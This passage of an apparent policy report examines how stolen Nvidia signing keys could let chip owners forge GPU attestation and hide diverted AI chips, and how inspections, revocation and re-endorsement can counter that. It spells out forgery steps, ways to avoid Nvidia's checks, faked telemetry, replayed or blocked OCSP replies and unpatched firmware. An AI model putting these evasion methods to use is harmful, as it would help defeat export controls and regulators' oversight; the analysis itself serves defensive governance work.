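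1. The company generates a new key pair on an ordinary computer. It uses the provisioner key to certify the new key in the missing GPU's name, with the same device identifier.
2. The computer signs a report that lists approved firmware. The server's software passes the report to Nvidia's service, which finds a valid certificate chain and matching measurements.
3. Fleet Intelligence adds the result to the company's inventory, where the false GPU looks the same as the real ones.
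4. The company's compliance staff download the inventory and declare that every chip is accounted for. They may sincerely believe it.
5. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, adds the declaration to its count of chips in Malaysia.

Nvidia's service receives the certificate that could expose the forgery, but the regulator may receive only a total. An inspector would then have no signature to test, and correcting the total would require the original reports.

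Nvidia might still notice. It says its attestation service collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity and certificates, so it could look for a GPU that reported from two networks or whose device identity certificate had changed. The buyer in China can avoid the first check by never contacting the service. The second works only if Nvidia compares whole certificates with its own records.

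A false GPU would also need a believable operating record, because Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature and use. The owner could copy readings from a neighbouring chip. The building's electricity meter is harder to fake, but it is a crude check. At roughly 1 kW each, a thousand missing GPUs would reduce the power demand of a 20,000-GPU site by about 5%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide.

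### What an inspection of 60 chips can find

A physical inspection does not depend on Nvidia's keys. Suppose an owner declares 20,000 chips, removes 1,000 of them, and uses forged identities so that all 20,000 still pass attestation. An inspector picks 60 of the declared chips at random and goes to look at them.

Each chip the inspector picks has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and finds three on average. These results depend on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the declared fleet. If 200 chips were missing instead of 1,000, the same inspection would find a missing chip only about 45% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95% again.

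The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses at random from a complete list of the chips and their positions in a building. If chips were removed a whole server at a time, inspecting whole servers is much less likely to detect the loss. Eight servers with eight GPUs each contain 64 chips, slightly more than the sample of 60, but if the owner has emptied 125 of 2,500 such servers, the inspector has only about a 34% chance of choosing an empty one. Choosing the 60 chips individually avoids this problem but requires opening many more servers.

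The owner also must not know in advance which positions will be checked. A sample of 60 will contain about three gaps, so an owner who received the list the night before could fill them with about three spare GPUs. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would allow this. The Commerce Department could correct the problem in the detailed rules.

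Finally, the inspector has to recognise a missing chip, since a dead GPU or an empty casing can look right in a rack. An attestation report requested over the normal network could come from the owner's forging computer, so the inspector should move the GPU to a machine the inspector controls, request a report there, and compare its public key with the one on file. If dummies fooled the inspector half the time, the probability of finding a gap would fall from 95% to about 78%.

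An inspector who finds an empty position where a chip should be can't tell from that alone how many other chips are missing or whether a stolen key is involved. But if that position passed attestation the same morning, the attestation was almost certainly forged, and the responder has a false certificate to trace. Without inspections, a regulator might never get that first clue.

### Earlier restrictions that owners defeated

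Consumer electronics companies have often tried to restrict what owners do with devices they have bought. Three of these restrictions failed in ways relevant to AI chips.

In February 2021, Nvidia added a limiter to the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. The aim was to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying up the cards. A spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The next month, Nvidia published a test driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but miners had already saved copies, which carried Nvidia's valid signature. For cards shipped from May, Nvidia required a newer driver with an updated limiter. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash was offering software that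 restored full mining speed on most limited cards, apparently without any stolen key.

HDCP, which encrypts video between a player and a screen, gave each approved device its own keys, and the licensing authority could blacklist a device whose keys had leaked. In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key from which the authority generated all the device keys, and Intel, which had developed the system, confirmed that it was genuine. The master key may have been calculated rather than stolen, because cryptographers had shown in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices were enough to work it out. Blacklisting then lost its value, since anyone could generate keys for a new device whenever the authority blocked an old one. A stolen provisioner key would let a chip owner do much the same.

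Sony lost control of signing keys for its PlayStation 3 console by reusing a number that should have been random for every signature. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow explained at a conference in Berlin that this let anyone with two signatures calculate the private key. The programmer George Hotz then published a key from an early stage of the console's start-up, which let owners run software that Sony had not approved. Sony sued Hotz and changed keys in an update. It also kept consoles without the update off its online network, which gave many owners a reason to install it. Others stayed on the old firmware so that they could keep running their own software.

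These comparisons are imperfect because millions of people owned the products, many of them hobbyists with time to spare, while far fewer companies run large AI data centres. Those companies also have contracts and export licences to lose. Nvidia has the kind of leverage Sony had, since an operator that wants next year's chips has a reason to cooperate, but that leverage doesn't extend to a smuggler who expects to buy only once.

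None of the three required a break-in at the vendor. A regulator who asks only whether a company's network has been breached could miss a release signed by mistake, or a key that someone worked out from the product.

### Who should be able to command the chips

CNAS supports rules built into chips because ordinary export controls are blunt and hard to enforce. If chips could prove what their owners were doing with them, the US could restrict particular users and uses, and would have less need to ban sales to whole countries. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It recommends starting with licences delivered by firmware update, then moving to hardware that shows evidence of tampering, and eventually to hardware that prevents it. It estimates that leading companies could build adequate hardware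 security in 18 months to four years. Even then, it would want regulators to track who owns the chips and inspect them.

Better hardware would protect the keys inside each chip, but not the vendor's provisioner and licence keys, which are kept elsewhere. If operators couldn't extract a chip's keys, they would have more reason to buy a stolen provisioner or licence key. A programme like CNAS's would therefore have to protect the vendor's signing systems as well as it protects the chips.

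Petrie, who proposed the embedded off-switch, and several co-authors have developed a broader idea called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, would monitor the chip's use and enforce agreed rules. Anyone could examine the design. The rules could change over time, which is useful because nobody knows which rules will be needed in five years. But whoever signs the updates decides what every chip enforces, so a thief with the update key could remove the rules altogether.

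Nvidia objects to any mechanism that would let someone disable a chip. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hard-wired controls create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government hold keys to them, and researchers found flaws that allowed people to tamper with it.

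This argument is strongest against a remote off-switch. A single command key accepted by every chip of a generation would be among the most valuable things a hostile government could steal, since Nvidia's GPUs run in hospitals and traffic systems as well as in AI data centres. The argument is weaker against location checks, where a thief could use a stolen key to give false answers but not to stop a machine. Nvidia seems to accept this distinction, because its monitoring software can't disable a GPU, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia's firmware-signing keys are already a single point of failure, because a thief with one of them could write firmware that disabled a chip even if Nvidia had never designed an off-switch.

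Nvidia's post distinguishes a hard-wired switch from optional software that the customer installs and controls. The second description fit Nvidia's monitoring tool well enough when the post appeared, but it is less accurate now that foreign neoclouds must install the tool to remain customers.

Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI agreement warn that a chip designer might misuse its signing authority, or that its government might force it to. Better security at Nvidia wouldn't solve this problem. The US could, for example, order a chip designer to sign firmware that disabled a rival's data centres or reported their activity to an intelligence agency. The signature would be genuine, so the rival's verifiers would accept it. They would have no technical way to tell whether the company had signed willingly or under orders, or whether a thief had used a stolen key.

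TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already raised a version of this concern, questioning Nvidia about whether location features could give the US access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could, but its denial can't settle the matter, because a company under a secret order might have to say the same thing. Signatures from several parties in different countries would help, but only if the chip required all of them.

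Commercial pressure can also affect the vendor's judgement. Nvidia certifies the chips, runs the service that checks them and profits from selling more of them. Tom's Hardware reports that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's GPU deployments "and counted every one". He may well be right, but a regulator who relies only on Nvidia's count is trusting a company with a financial interest in the answer, and the count could be wrong even without a theft. This is another reason for the government to choose and carry out some inspections itself.

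### Whether revocation makes a theft temporary

For reports, the damage from a stolen key is mostly temporary because the vendor can revoke the key and issue another. The regulator or its verification service decides which certificates to accept, so it can reject everything under a stolen provisioner key without the chip owners' help. The genuine chips under that key would then need new certificates. If issuing them involved physically confirming that each chip was present, the owner with 1,000 missing chips would have to account for them.

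Revoking the stolen keys would end the false reports, but the chips would already be somewhere else. If the theft went undiscovered for a year, 1,000 chips in continuous use would have given their buyers up to 8.76 million chip-hours of computing. The buyers could also keep using the chips after that, because a reporting scheme doesn't disable them.

The reply is much less convincing for licences, which the chip checks while it is in the owner's possession. Petrie's design builds the public key into the circuitry, so the chip will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip works. Using a separate key for each batch would not help the batch whose key was stolen. If the public key is in firmware instead, the vendor can replace it with an update, but an owner with a supply of forged licences has no reason to install one.

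CNAS's proposed security module would block a chip whose firmware was out of date, but this would force the owner to update only if the module had a trustworthy way to learn which version was current. If it learned this from the licence, a thief could issue a licence that listed the old version as current, and the chip would keep running. To make the update unavoidable, the chip would have to depend on something the thief couldn't forge, such as a message signed with a separate key that was still secret.

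Owners will cooperate in revoking a stolen command key because they want their chips to reject it. Successful revocation depends on whether the chips can replace the key and whether owners can update them before the attacker's command arrives.

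## Revoking a stolen key in deployed hardware

To revoke a stolen key, a company has to make everything that checks its signatures reject the ones made with that key. Verifier software checks the signatures that identify chips and approve firmware measurements, and the company can reach most of that software over the internet within about a day. Revoking a firmware key is harder because the check happens inside chips that customers own. Each owner has to install an update, and the update works only if the chip's designers left a way to replace the key.

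### How a verifier learns that a certificate is bad

Revoking a certificate doesn't change it, so a verifier has to check for revocation separately. The issuer can regularly sign a list of the certificates it has revoked, called a revocation list, which verifiers download. A verifier can use a saved list offline, but it will miss later revocations. Alternatively, the verifier can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query a server about a particular certificate and get a signed reply.

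Nvidia uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to its *Releases*, it opened its status service in July 2023 for the certificates of H100 GPUs and their reference-value files, and added its switch chips in August 2024.

Nvidia's newest attestation result format gives each certificate chain's expiry date, its status, the reason for any revocation, and whether the server's reply was fresh and correctly signed. The previous format combined most of this into one true-or-false value, so a customer couldn't tell a revoked certificate from an expired one. Customers who still use that format should switch before an incident, because the two require very different responses.

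One possible revocation reason is "CERT_HOLD", which triggers a warning in the result. Nvidia's compatibility matrix refers to the same status for reference-value files. Under the general standard for certificates, a hold is the only revocation the issuer can later undo, so it would suit the first hours of an incident, when the company suspects a theft but hasn't confirmed it. Nvidia's list of result entries doesn't specify whether a GPU whose certificate is on hold passes or fails overall, so customers should decide beforehand whether their own software will send data to one.

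If someone steals a provisioner key, which a factory uses to certify individual GPUs, Nvidia would have to revoke the provisioner's own certificate. Revoking the forged GPU certificates one by one would be futile because the thief can make another in seconds. But revoking the provisioner's certificate would also make every genuine GPU certified with that key fail verification.

If a certificate in the GPU's chain has been revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that customers "stop the use of the current device or software and obtain a replacement". If the revoked certificate is in the chain for a reference-value file, they "must switch to an unrevoked version" of the driver or start-up firmware.

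This advice makes sense when one chip's key has leaked. After the theft of a provisioner key, the same advice would reach the owners of thousands of working GPUs whose keys are still secret. Those GPUs need new certificates, and Nvidia would have to tell the owners this before they started returning hardware.

### When the status service's own keys are stolen

The status server signs its replies with a key that has its own certificate. In Nvidia's sample reply, the same intermediate authority for H100 reference values issued both the server's certificate and the certificate being checked. This arrangement is standard, but it would let a thief with the authority's key certify a false status server that answers "good" for any certificate the authority had issued.

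A verifier can still catch this by checking the status of the authority's own certificate, because that reply should come from a server that the next level up has certified. Nvidia's verifier checks the status of every certificate in the chain. Customers who write their own software should do the same, since checking only the lowest certificate would leave them relying on the thief's server.

The server's certificate in the sample also includes an instruction not to check its status. Without some such rule, a verifier would need a second reply to trust the first, a third to trust the second, and so on. But the instruction also means Nvidia can't easily withdraw the certificate if someone steals the server's key. The sample certificate was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, so a thief who took the key early could have used it for a long time, though only by intercepting customers'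 requests.

### Saved answers, failed requests and clusters without internet

Verifiers save status replies to avoid requesting them repeatedly. Nvidia's sample reply is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that received "good" a minute before a revocation could accept the certificate for almost another day. In Nvidia's *OCSP Client*, the customer can set a shorter limit.

A dishonest server operator could get a similar delay by recording a "good" reply and returning it after the revocation. Including a random number in each request prevents this if the verifier checks that the reply contains the same number. Nvidia's documentation describes the number as optional, and its sample command omits it. Customers who rent from an operator they don't trust should require the number.

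Revocation also does not affect a session that has already begun. If a customer attests a GPU once and then trains a model on it for six weeks, a revocation in the first week makes no difference until the customer attests the GPU again. Attesting daily would reduce that delay to about a day, plus however long a saved revocation reply stays valid.

Nvidia's online verification service returns an error and no usable result if it can't reach the status server, or if the reply is "revoked" or "unknown". This is safe, but it lets anyone who can block the connection stop attestation. Web browsers have generally carried on when a status request fails, because users won't put up with websites that stop working. A customer's software could do the same for GPUs, perhaps to keep a service running during an outage. An attacker could then get a revoked certificate accepted just by blocking the status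 request.

Clusters without an internet connection can never query Nvidia directly for certificate statuses, and even Intel's local verifier depends on Nvidia for them. An isolated cluster could send its requests through one tightly controlled relay. It could also import signed replies each day, since a signed reply is equally trustworthy however it arrives.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that works roughly this way. The machine being checked can send its certificates and related data along with its report, so the code that checks the report doesn't need network access. The paper demonstrates the verifier on AMD and Intel processors, not Nvidia GPUs, and acknowledges that no verifier of this kind can detect false statements from a trusted party that an attacker has compromised.

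An offline verifier uses its own clock to check whether a hand-carried reply has expired. If a dishonest operator can set that clock back, the verifier will accept an old "good" reply indefinitely. The verifier therefore needs a source of time that the operator doesn't control.

### Why a root key cannot revoke itself

Each certificate below the root can be revoked with a higher key, but there is no key above the root. Nvidia could use the root key to sign a statement that the root is no longer trustworthy, and a verifier that received it would have good reason to accept it, because only Nvidia or a thief could have signed it. But a thief with the same key could sign a later statement that the root is still trustworthy, or stop the first one from arriving. Ordinary verifiers don't check for such a statement, and trust the root because they already have a copy of it.

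If a root key is stolen, the remedy is to remove the copy of its root certificate from every verifier. In Nvidia's Python tools, that copy is a file that comes with the attestation software, and the troubleshooting guide tells users to reinstall the software if the file is missing. Nvidia could replace the copy in its own online service at once. Customers who run the verifier themselves would have to install a new version and authenticate it without relying on the stolen key.

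Some customers would take a long time to update their verifiers. In August 2025 Nvidia changed how clients identify themselves to the status service, and users of its toolkit needed version 2.6.2 or later for this to work. A change like that causes errors that alert customers to update, but a verifier that still trusts a stolen root key keeps running without errors.

Operators of switch units whose security chips accept only Nvidia's certificates would have to wait for the company to supply new ones.

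### Choosing a revocation date

A company that revokes a code-signing certificate has to choose the date from which its signatures become invalid, as Adobe did. Genuine software signed before that date keeps working if an independent service recorded the signing time.

Imagine a company that signs ten driver packages a month. Its logs show that the break-in happened between 1 March and 1 June, and the earliest known forgery dates from 10 June. If the company revokes from 1 March, about 33 genuine packages stop working. If it revokes from 10 June, they all keep working, but so does any forgery that the thief signed in the previous 14 weeks. The earlier date is usually better, because the company can re-sign the 33 packages with a new key but can't find forgeries that nobody has reported.

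A cutoff date is much less useful for the certificates that identify GPUs, because a thief with a provisioner key can backdate forged certificates to before the theft. Unless somebody independent recorded when the factory issued each certificate, the verifier can't tell whether a certificate predates the theft. Nvidia would need to compare certificates with the factory's own records, or reject all of them and certify the genuine GPUs again.

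Chips that check firmware at start-up typically have no trustworthy clock, so they can't enforce a cutoff date. They use version numbers instead, which involves the same kind of compromise, because a chip that refuses everything below version 5 also refuses genuine copies of version 4, including any that an operator kept as a backup.

### Making chips reject a firmware key

A chip can replace a firmware key only if it already recognises another one. Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation* describes the procedure for its Jetson products, which are small computers for robots and similar devices. Companies that build products around Jetson chips sign the start-up software with their own keys and burn hashes of the public keys into fuses. The Orin generation has room for three keys, and the newer Thor generation has room for 16.

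On Orin, the manufacturer can revoke a key later only if it burned in all three signing keys when it made the device. The chip accepts software signed with any key that hasn't been revoked, so a thief could use a stolen spare immediately, and the manufacturer has to protect the two spares as carefully as the key it uses. If the first key leaks, the manufacturer signs an update with the second or third, and the update permanently disables the first.

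Neither generation can revoke its last key. This prevents a mistake from leaving a device unable to accept any software, but if someone steals that key, the manufacturer can fix the problem only by replacing the chip. The last key should therefore be the hardest to access and the last to come into use.

Revocation can also make a device unable to start if its backup software still depends on the old key. Thor keeps two copies of its start-up software and won't revoke a key that the inactive copy still uses. A remote update changes only the inactive copy, so the owner has to do it twice:

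1. The owner updates the inactive copy and restarts the device from it.
2. The owner updates the other copy, which is now inactive, and restarts again. The chip then revokes the old key.

An owner who stops after step 1 has a device that runs the new software but still accepts the stolen key. The software version alone doesn't show whether the chip has revoked the key, so anyone managing a fleet should ask for confirmation that it has.

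For revocation to work properly, Jetson also needs rollback protection, which Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes. Without it, an attacker could install an old, flawed release signed with a key that hasn't been revoked, and use the flaw to break into the device.

Nvidia's data-centre equipment has similar controls, at least in part. Nvidia's manual for the management controller of its GB200 switch unit shows one command to revoke keys and another to raise the minimum security version that anyone can install. In the manual's sample output for the controller, keys 25 to 31 are allowed and the other 57 of 64 are revoked. Many of the revoked numbers may never have been used for that product, so the list probably doesn't mean that 57 keys were stolen. Key 25 is active, which appears to leave six spares.

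The manual doesn't establish that the H100 GPU has an equivalent command, so a responder shouldn't assume that it does. Caliptra, an open design for a security processor that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2022, specifies fuses for revoking a vendor's keys and setting a minimum firmware version. The H100 came out before Caliptra, and these fuses can't be added to existing chips.

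The update also has to reach the machines, which can be slow. According to Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, the July 2026 release for these servers added a Microsoft key dating from 2023, which the server uses to decide whose changes to its Secure Boot settings to accept. This was routine maintenance, and Nvidia would surely move faster after a theft. But each operator still had to download and install the firmware package containing the key, usually with some downtime.

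### Owners who refuse the update

A chip will keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key until its owner installs the update that revokes the key. Some owners will delay because they are worried about breaking a working cluster, or because they can't return to an older version afterwards. Others may want the old key to keep working. For example, a cloud operator may hope to read customers' data, or a company may be evading limits on its chips.

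A customer can still refuse to use such a machine. Nvidia already sets minimum versions for confidential computing. Its release notes for one set of these features require Hopper firmware 1.8.0 on the H100 and H200, and local verifier 2.5.0 or later. After a theft, a customer could require a release signed with the replacement key. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates behind the reference values for older releases, so that verifiers everywhere would reject those releases.

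This works well if the stolen key signs only firmware that loads late in start-up, because attestation still exposes forged firmware and the customer won't send it any data.

If the stolen key signs the earliest firmware, the customer needs better evidence, because forged code could report the approved version and measurements. The most useful evidence would be a report of whether the chip still accepts the old key, made by permanent code that the thief can't change. Caliptra's start-up code adds to its measurements the number of the vendor key that verified the firmware, so a verifier can reject a device that started with a revoked key. The GB200 switch unit lists its revoked keys, but the manual shows that list as an ordinary reply from the management controller, separate from the signed measurements. The list is useful to an honest owner checking a fleet, but a customer who distrusts the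 owner has little reason to believe it.

None of this affects an owner who has no outside customers and never asks for anyone's approval. A smuggler running a private cluster can keep the old firmware for as long as the chips last.

### Stuxnet and Microsoft's blocklist

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, installed Windows drivers with valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The attackers signed the drivers on 25 January 2010. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, discovered the worm 143 days later, on 17 June. The certificate authority, VeriSign, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, 29 days after the discovery.

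The attackers had a second key by then. On 17 July the security company ESET found a related driver signed with a key belonging to JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company. Someone had compiled it on 14 July, before VeriSign revoked the Realtek certificate. VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July, five days after the discovery. Researchers were already studying Stuxnet, and VeriSign had just dealt with the same problem.

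Revoking the certificates didn't necessarily stop the drivers from loading. As the Nvidia case showed, Windows has long accepted some drivers with expired certificates, and it may not check whether a driver's certificate has been revoked either. Microsoft's more direct tool is a blocklist of drivers that Windows must refuse, including those signed with certificates that criminals have used for malware. It has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11.

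The blocklist can reject a stolen key even when the certificate system doesn't, but it depends on Windows updates. Microsoft has said that it normally revises the list with major releases, once or twice a year. The researcher Will Dormann found that Windows 10 machines with the feature had received no new entries since 2019, though their owners may have installed every update. Microsoft then acknowledged, in October 2022, a gap in distributing the list across versions of Windows.

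Microsoft is also cautious about what it blocks, because rejecting a driver can disable hardware or crash a computer. This is the revocation-date problem on a much larger scale. Realtek supplies sound and network chips for many PCs, so blocking everything the company had ever signed would have done more damage to ordinary users than Stuxnet did.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

For one verifier, the period of exposure is roughly the sum of four delays:

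exposure = detection + decision + saved replies + verifier updates

The detection period runs from the thief's first use of the key until the company learns of it. The decision period includes confirming the theft and revoking the certificate. Saved replies can then add a delay of up to a day with Nvidia's sample settings. Verifier updates add to the delay when customers have to install new software, as they do after the theft of a root key.

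The table compares a provisioner key with a root key, and a quiet theft with one that the thief announces. In each case, the customer attests before every session. The table assumes that a quiet theft takes 90 days to detect, compared with 143 days in the Stuxnet case. It also assumes one day to notice a published key, three days to decide, and 60 days for the customer to replace a stolen root. The 60-day figure is a guess, and the history of the Windows blocklist suggests that it could be far too low.

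| Theft | Detection | Decision | Saved replies | Verifier updates | Total | Largest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioner key, copied quietly | 90 days | 3 days | 1 day | 0 | 94 days | Detection, 96% |
| Provisioner key, published | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day | 0 | 5 days | Decision, 60% |
| Root key, copied quietly | 90 days | 3 days | 0 | 60 days | 153 days | Detection, 59% |
| Root key, published | 1 day | 3 days | 0 | 60 days | 64 days | Verifier updates, 94% |

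When the thief keeps quiet, the exposure depends mostly on how long the theft goes undetected. After a quiet provisioner theft, it would fall by about 1% if the customer saved replies for an hour instead of a day, but by nearly half if the theft were detected in 45 days. Faster revocation therefore does little against a careful thief, and the company would gain much more from comparing the certificates in use with its factory records.

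After a provisioner key is published, the company's hesitation causes the largest delay. A temporary hold within 12 hours would cut the total delay from 5 days to 2.5, if customers' software treated a hold as a failure. Shorter-lived replies also start to matter in this case, and limiting their lifetime to an hour would save almost another day.

The sum doesn't work as well for a firmware key, because each chip has its own owner and some owners will never update. Preparing the fix can also take months. AMD took 83 days after Google reported the microcode flaw to send its customers a fix, even though it still had sole control of its signing key. A company that also had to introduce a replacement key and test it on every product that used the old one might take longer. If an owner refuses the update, the exposure ends only when the chip stops running or other people stop accepting its reports.

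## Replacing the key and certifying existing devices again

When a vendor revokes a stolen provisioner key, verifiers also reject the genuine GPUs that the factory certified with it, although those GPUs' own keys are still secret. The vendor can make verifiers accept them again by creating a replacement key and using it to sign new certificates for the GPUs' existing keys. How much work this process, called re-endorsement, takes depends mainly on which key the thief took.

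### The procedure in order

The theft of a root key needs the longest procedure:

1. The vendor creates a new root key on equipment that the intruder never reached.
2. The vendor sends the new root certificate to everyone who runs a verifier. For a while, verifiers accept both roots.
3. The vendor re-endorses the devices, so that each one has a certificate chain ending at the new root.
4. The vendor sets a cut-off date, after which verifiers reject chains that end at the old root.
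5. After that date, everyone who runs a verifier deletes the old root from it.

The vendor has to get the thief out of its network before step 1, or the thief may take the new key too. In step 2, customers need something other than the old root's signature to prove that the new root came from the vendor. The vendor could publish the new root's fingerprint in several places that a thief is unlikely to control at once, such as the vendor's website, letters from support staff to customers, and a software package signed with an unrelated key.

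When a company replaces a key routinely, verifiers can accept both the old and new roots for a year without harm. After a theft, forgeries pass for as long as verifiers still accept the old root.

A list of known certificates would remove most of this danger. If a thief stole a provisioner key, the vendor could publish the hash of every device certificate it issued before the theft. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 20,000 GPUs would take up 640 KB. A verifier with the list could accept only the certificates on it, so the genuine GPUs would keep working while the vendor prepared new certificates. Verifier software would have to support such a list before the theft, and the vendor would have to sign the list with a key that was still safe.

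### What goes wrong in a different order

If devices switch to their new certificates before verifiers have the new root, verifiers reject genuine devices. Customers will notice at once, and the vendor can fix the problem by distributing the root.

If the vendor retires the old root before it has re-endorsed the devices, they all fail attestation at once. The vendor may then struggle to deliver the new certificates, because the delivery system may depend on the old ones. Windows PCs face a version of this problem in 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Windows Updateの証明書が2027年に期限切れ、影響を受けるOSと対処方法* (2026), certificates that PCs use to connect to Windows Update expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. A PC that lacks the replacements by then can't connect to Windows Update, which is how most PCs would receive them. Owners of supported versions can still download the necessary update manually from Microsoft's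 online catalogue. An AI chip vendor would likewise need another way to deliver certificates to machines that were already failing attestation.

The most damaging mistake is to certify devices again before checking which ones are real. If the vendor issues a new certificate to every device that presents an old one, it will also certify GPUs that the thief invented. Those GPUs would then have valid certificates under the new key, so nobody would have a reason to check them again.

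Some vendors never finish step 5. Harper (2026) reports in *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* that outdated start-up programs signed by Microsoft could bypass PCs' start-up checks for more than a decade.

### Why the kind of loss decides the cost

If the thief took only the root key, the keys below it are still secret, and the vendor can use the new root key to sign a new certificate for each existing model key. The provisioner and device certificates below the model key remain valid, so a single new certificate might restore every GPU of that model. Most of the work is updating the verifiers. A vendor that isn't sure the lower keys are safe has to replace those as well.

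If the thief took a provisioner key, verifiers can keep their existing root, because the model key can certify a new provisioner. But every GPU certified with the stolen key needs a new certificate.

These certificates are easy to issue. Each one is useless without the matching private key, so the vendor can put them all on an open server without checking who downloads them. It can even issue one for a GPU whose current owner it doesn't know.

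The vendor needs a list of the genuine GPUs' public keys that was made before the theft and that the intruder could not have edited. It can't compile one afterward by asking GPUs to report their keys, because the thief could submit keys for invented GPUs, with certificates that looked just as valid. If there is any doubt about the list, the vendor can compare it with shipping records or with attestation reports that customers saved before the break-in. Without such a list, someone has to inspect the GPUs in person.

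If the thief has the device keys themselves, certifying them again doesn't help, because the new certificate would also work with the thief's copy of the key. The chip needs a new key or has to be replaced. Even if the chip can generate a new key, the vendor has to verify that the request to certify it came from the chip, since the thief could sign such a request with the old key. To do that, the vendor needs either a second secret that the thief doesn't have or a person at the machine.

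### A fleet of 20,000 GPUs

The costs are easier to compare for a particular fleet. Suppose a vendor has sold 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers of eight, and the factory certified all of them with one provisioner key. The following figures are assumptions:

- 17,000 GPUs are in data centres with an internet connection, and 100 of these don't match the factory's list.
- 2,000 are on isolated networks at 20 sites.
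- The first owners have resold 1,000, and the vendor doesn't know who has them.
- A replacement GPU costs $30,000.

If someone steals the provisioner key, a signing device that makes 100 signatures a second can produce all the new certificates in 200 seconds. The connected servers download theirs automatically. Staff spend an hour inspecting each of the 100 unmatched GPUs, or 100 hours. A technician spends an eight-hour day at each isolated site, which adds 160 hours.

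Isolated sites need particular care because their verifiers may not have received the revocation and would keep accepting the thief's certificates. The technician should load the new certificates before the revocation so that the site keeps working.

The new owners of the resold GPUs can download certificates like anyone else, but they first have to learn that they need to. If half of these GPUs get new certificates before the cut-off date, the other 500, or 2.5% of the fleet, will fail attestation on that date. Their owners can still get new certificates later, so a strict cut-off date harms them only temporarily.

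Suppose the factory kept copies of the private device keys and the thief took all 20,000. If the chips can generate new keys, two people have to spend an hour at each server to confirm that the requests to certify those keys come from real GPUs. If the keys are fixed, only new hardware will restore attestation.

| Part of the fleet | Provisioner key stolen | Device keys stolen, chips can generate new ones | Device keys stolen, keys fixed |
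|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 connected | Automatic download; 100 hours of inspections | 4,250 hours of visits | $510 million |
| 2,000 isolated | 160 hours of visits | 500 hours of visits | $60 million |
| 1,000 resold | About 500 fail until their owners act | All fail until their owners come forward | $30 million, if the owners come forward |
| Total | 260 hours | 4,750 hours | $600 million |

The visits take about 18 times as much labour as re-endorsement, and replacing the hardware costs far more than either. Few owners would replace every GPU, because one with a stolen device key still computes as well as before and could be moved to work that doesn't need attestation. If only 2,000 of the GPUs handled confidential data, replacing those would cost $60 million. A regulator using attestation to count chips would still have to send inspectors to the other 18,000.

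The theft of one chip's key costs much less to fix, because the vendor revokes one certificate and the owner replaces one GPU. The $600 million case arises only if attackers steal a store of device keys from the vendor or factory, or find a flaw that lets them extract keys from many chips remotely.

### Intel and AMD keys that change with the firmware

Intel and AMD have designed server processors whose signing keys change when the firmware changes, mainly to deal with firmware flaws. The same feature can also help after some key thefts.

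Intel calls its process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the parts of a processor's hardware and firmware that its security depends on. The process lets customers check whether a machine has the fixes for known vulnerabilities. According to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, each processor or server has a provisioning certification key, the kind of key that Chuang and colleagues extracted in *TEE.fail*. The key is unique to the hardware and its firmware level, so a firmware update that raises the level gives the processor a new key, and Intel issues a certificate for it. A separate identifier for the machine stays the same.

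For servers with several processors, Intel stores each machine's root keys and derives from them the public keys that it certifies, so it already knows which new key to expect. Intel's older technology required an exchange with each processor. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016), a talk about that earlier system, describes how a processor proves its identity to Intel's server with an embedded key and then registers a new attestation key. On client PCs that used this kind of key, the software contacted Intel's servers and replaced the key automatically. According to Intel, this needed an internet connection, so a machine without one would have kept its old key.

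Intel also has to choose when machines without the latest update count as "out of date." If it chose the day of release, customers could lose service on a large share of their servers, so it supports grace periods. An operator can download the existing verification data the day before the new data appears and use it until it expires, which Intel says is typically 30 days. During that time the operator updates the firmware and then the certificates. Intel also publishes new data on two schedules, and says that customers who request the "early" version get it 12 months before those who use the default. That delay is reasonable for a flaw that is hard to exploit. After a key theft, customers on the default schedule should switch to the early one, because otherwise they may keep accepting old keys for another year.

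It is less clear how well TCB recovery works against someone who has already extracted a key. After the *TEE.fail* research appeared, a user named Elod asked about this on Intel's support forum, in a thread titled *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. Elod was particularly worried about second-hand processors, because an attacker could extract a key months or years before selling one. The thread shows no reply. Going by Intel's description of the keys, a thief who had only the old key shouldn't be able to calculate the new one, but a thief who still had access to the machine could extract the new key too. An owner would therefore want to secure the server physically before updating it, and customers' verifiers would have to require the new firmware level.

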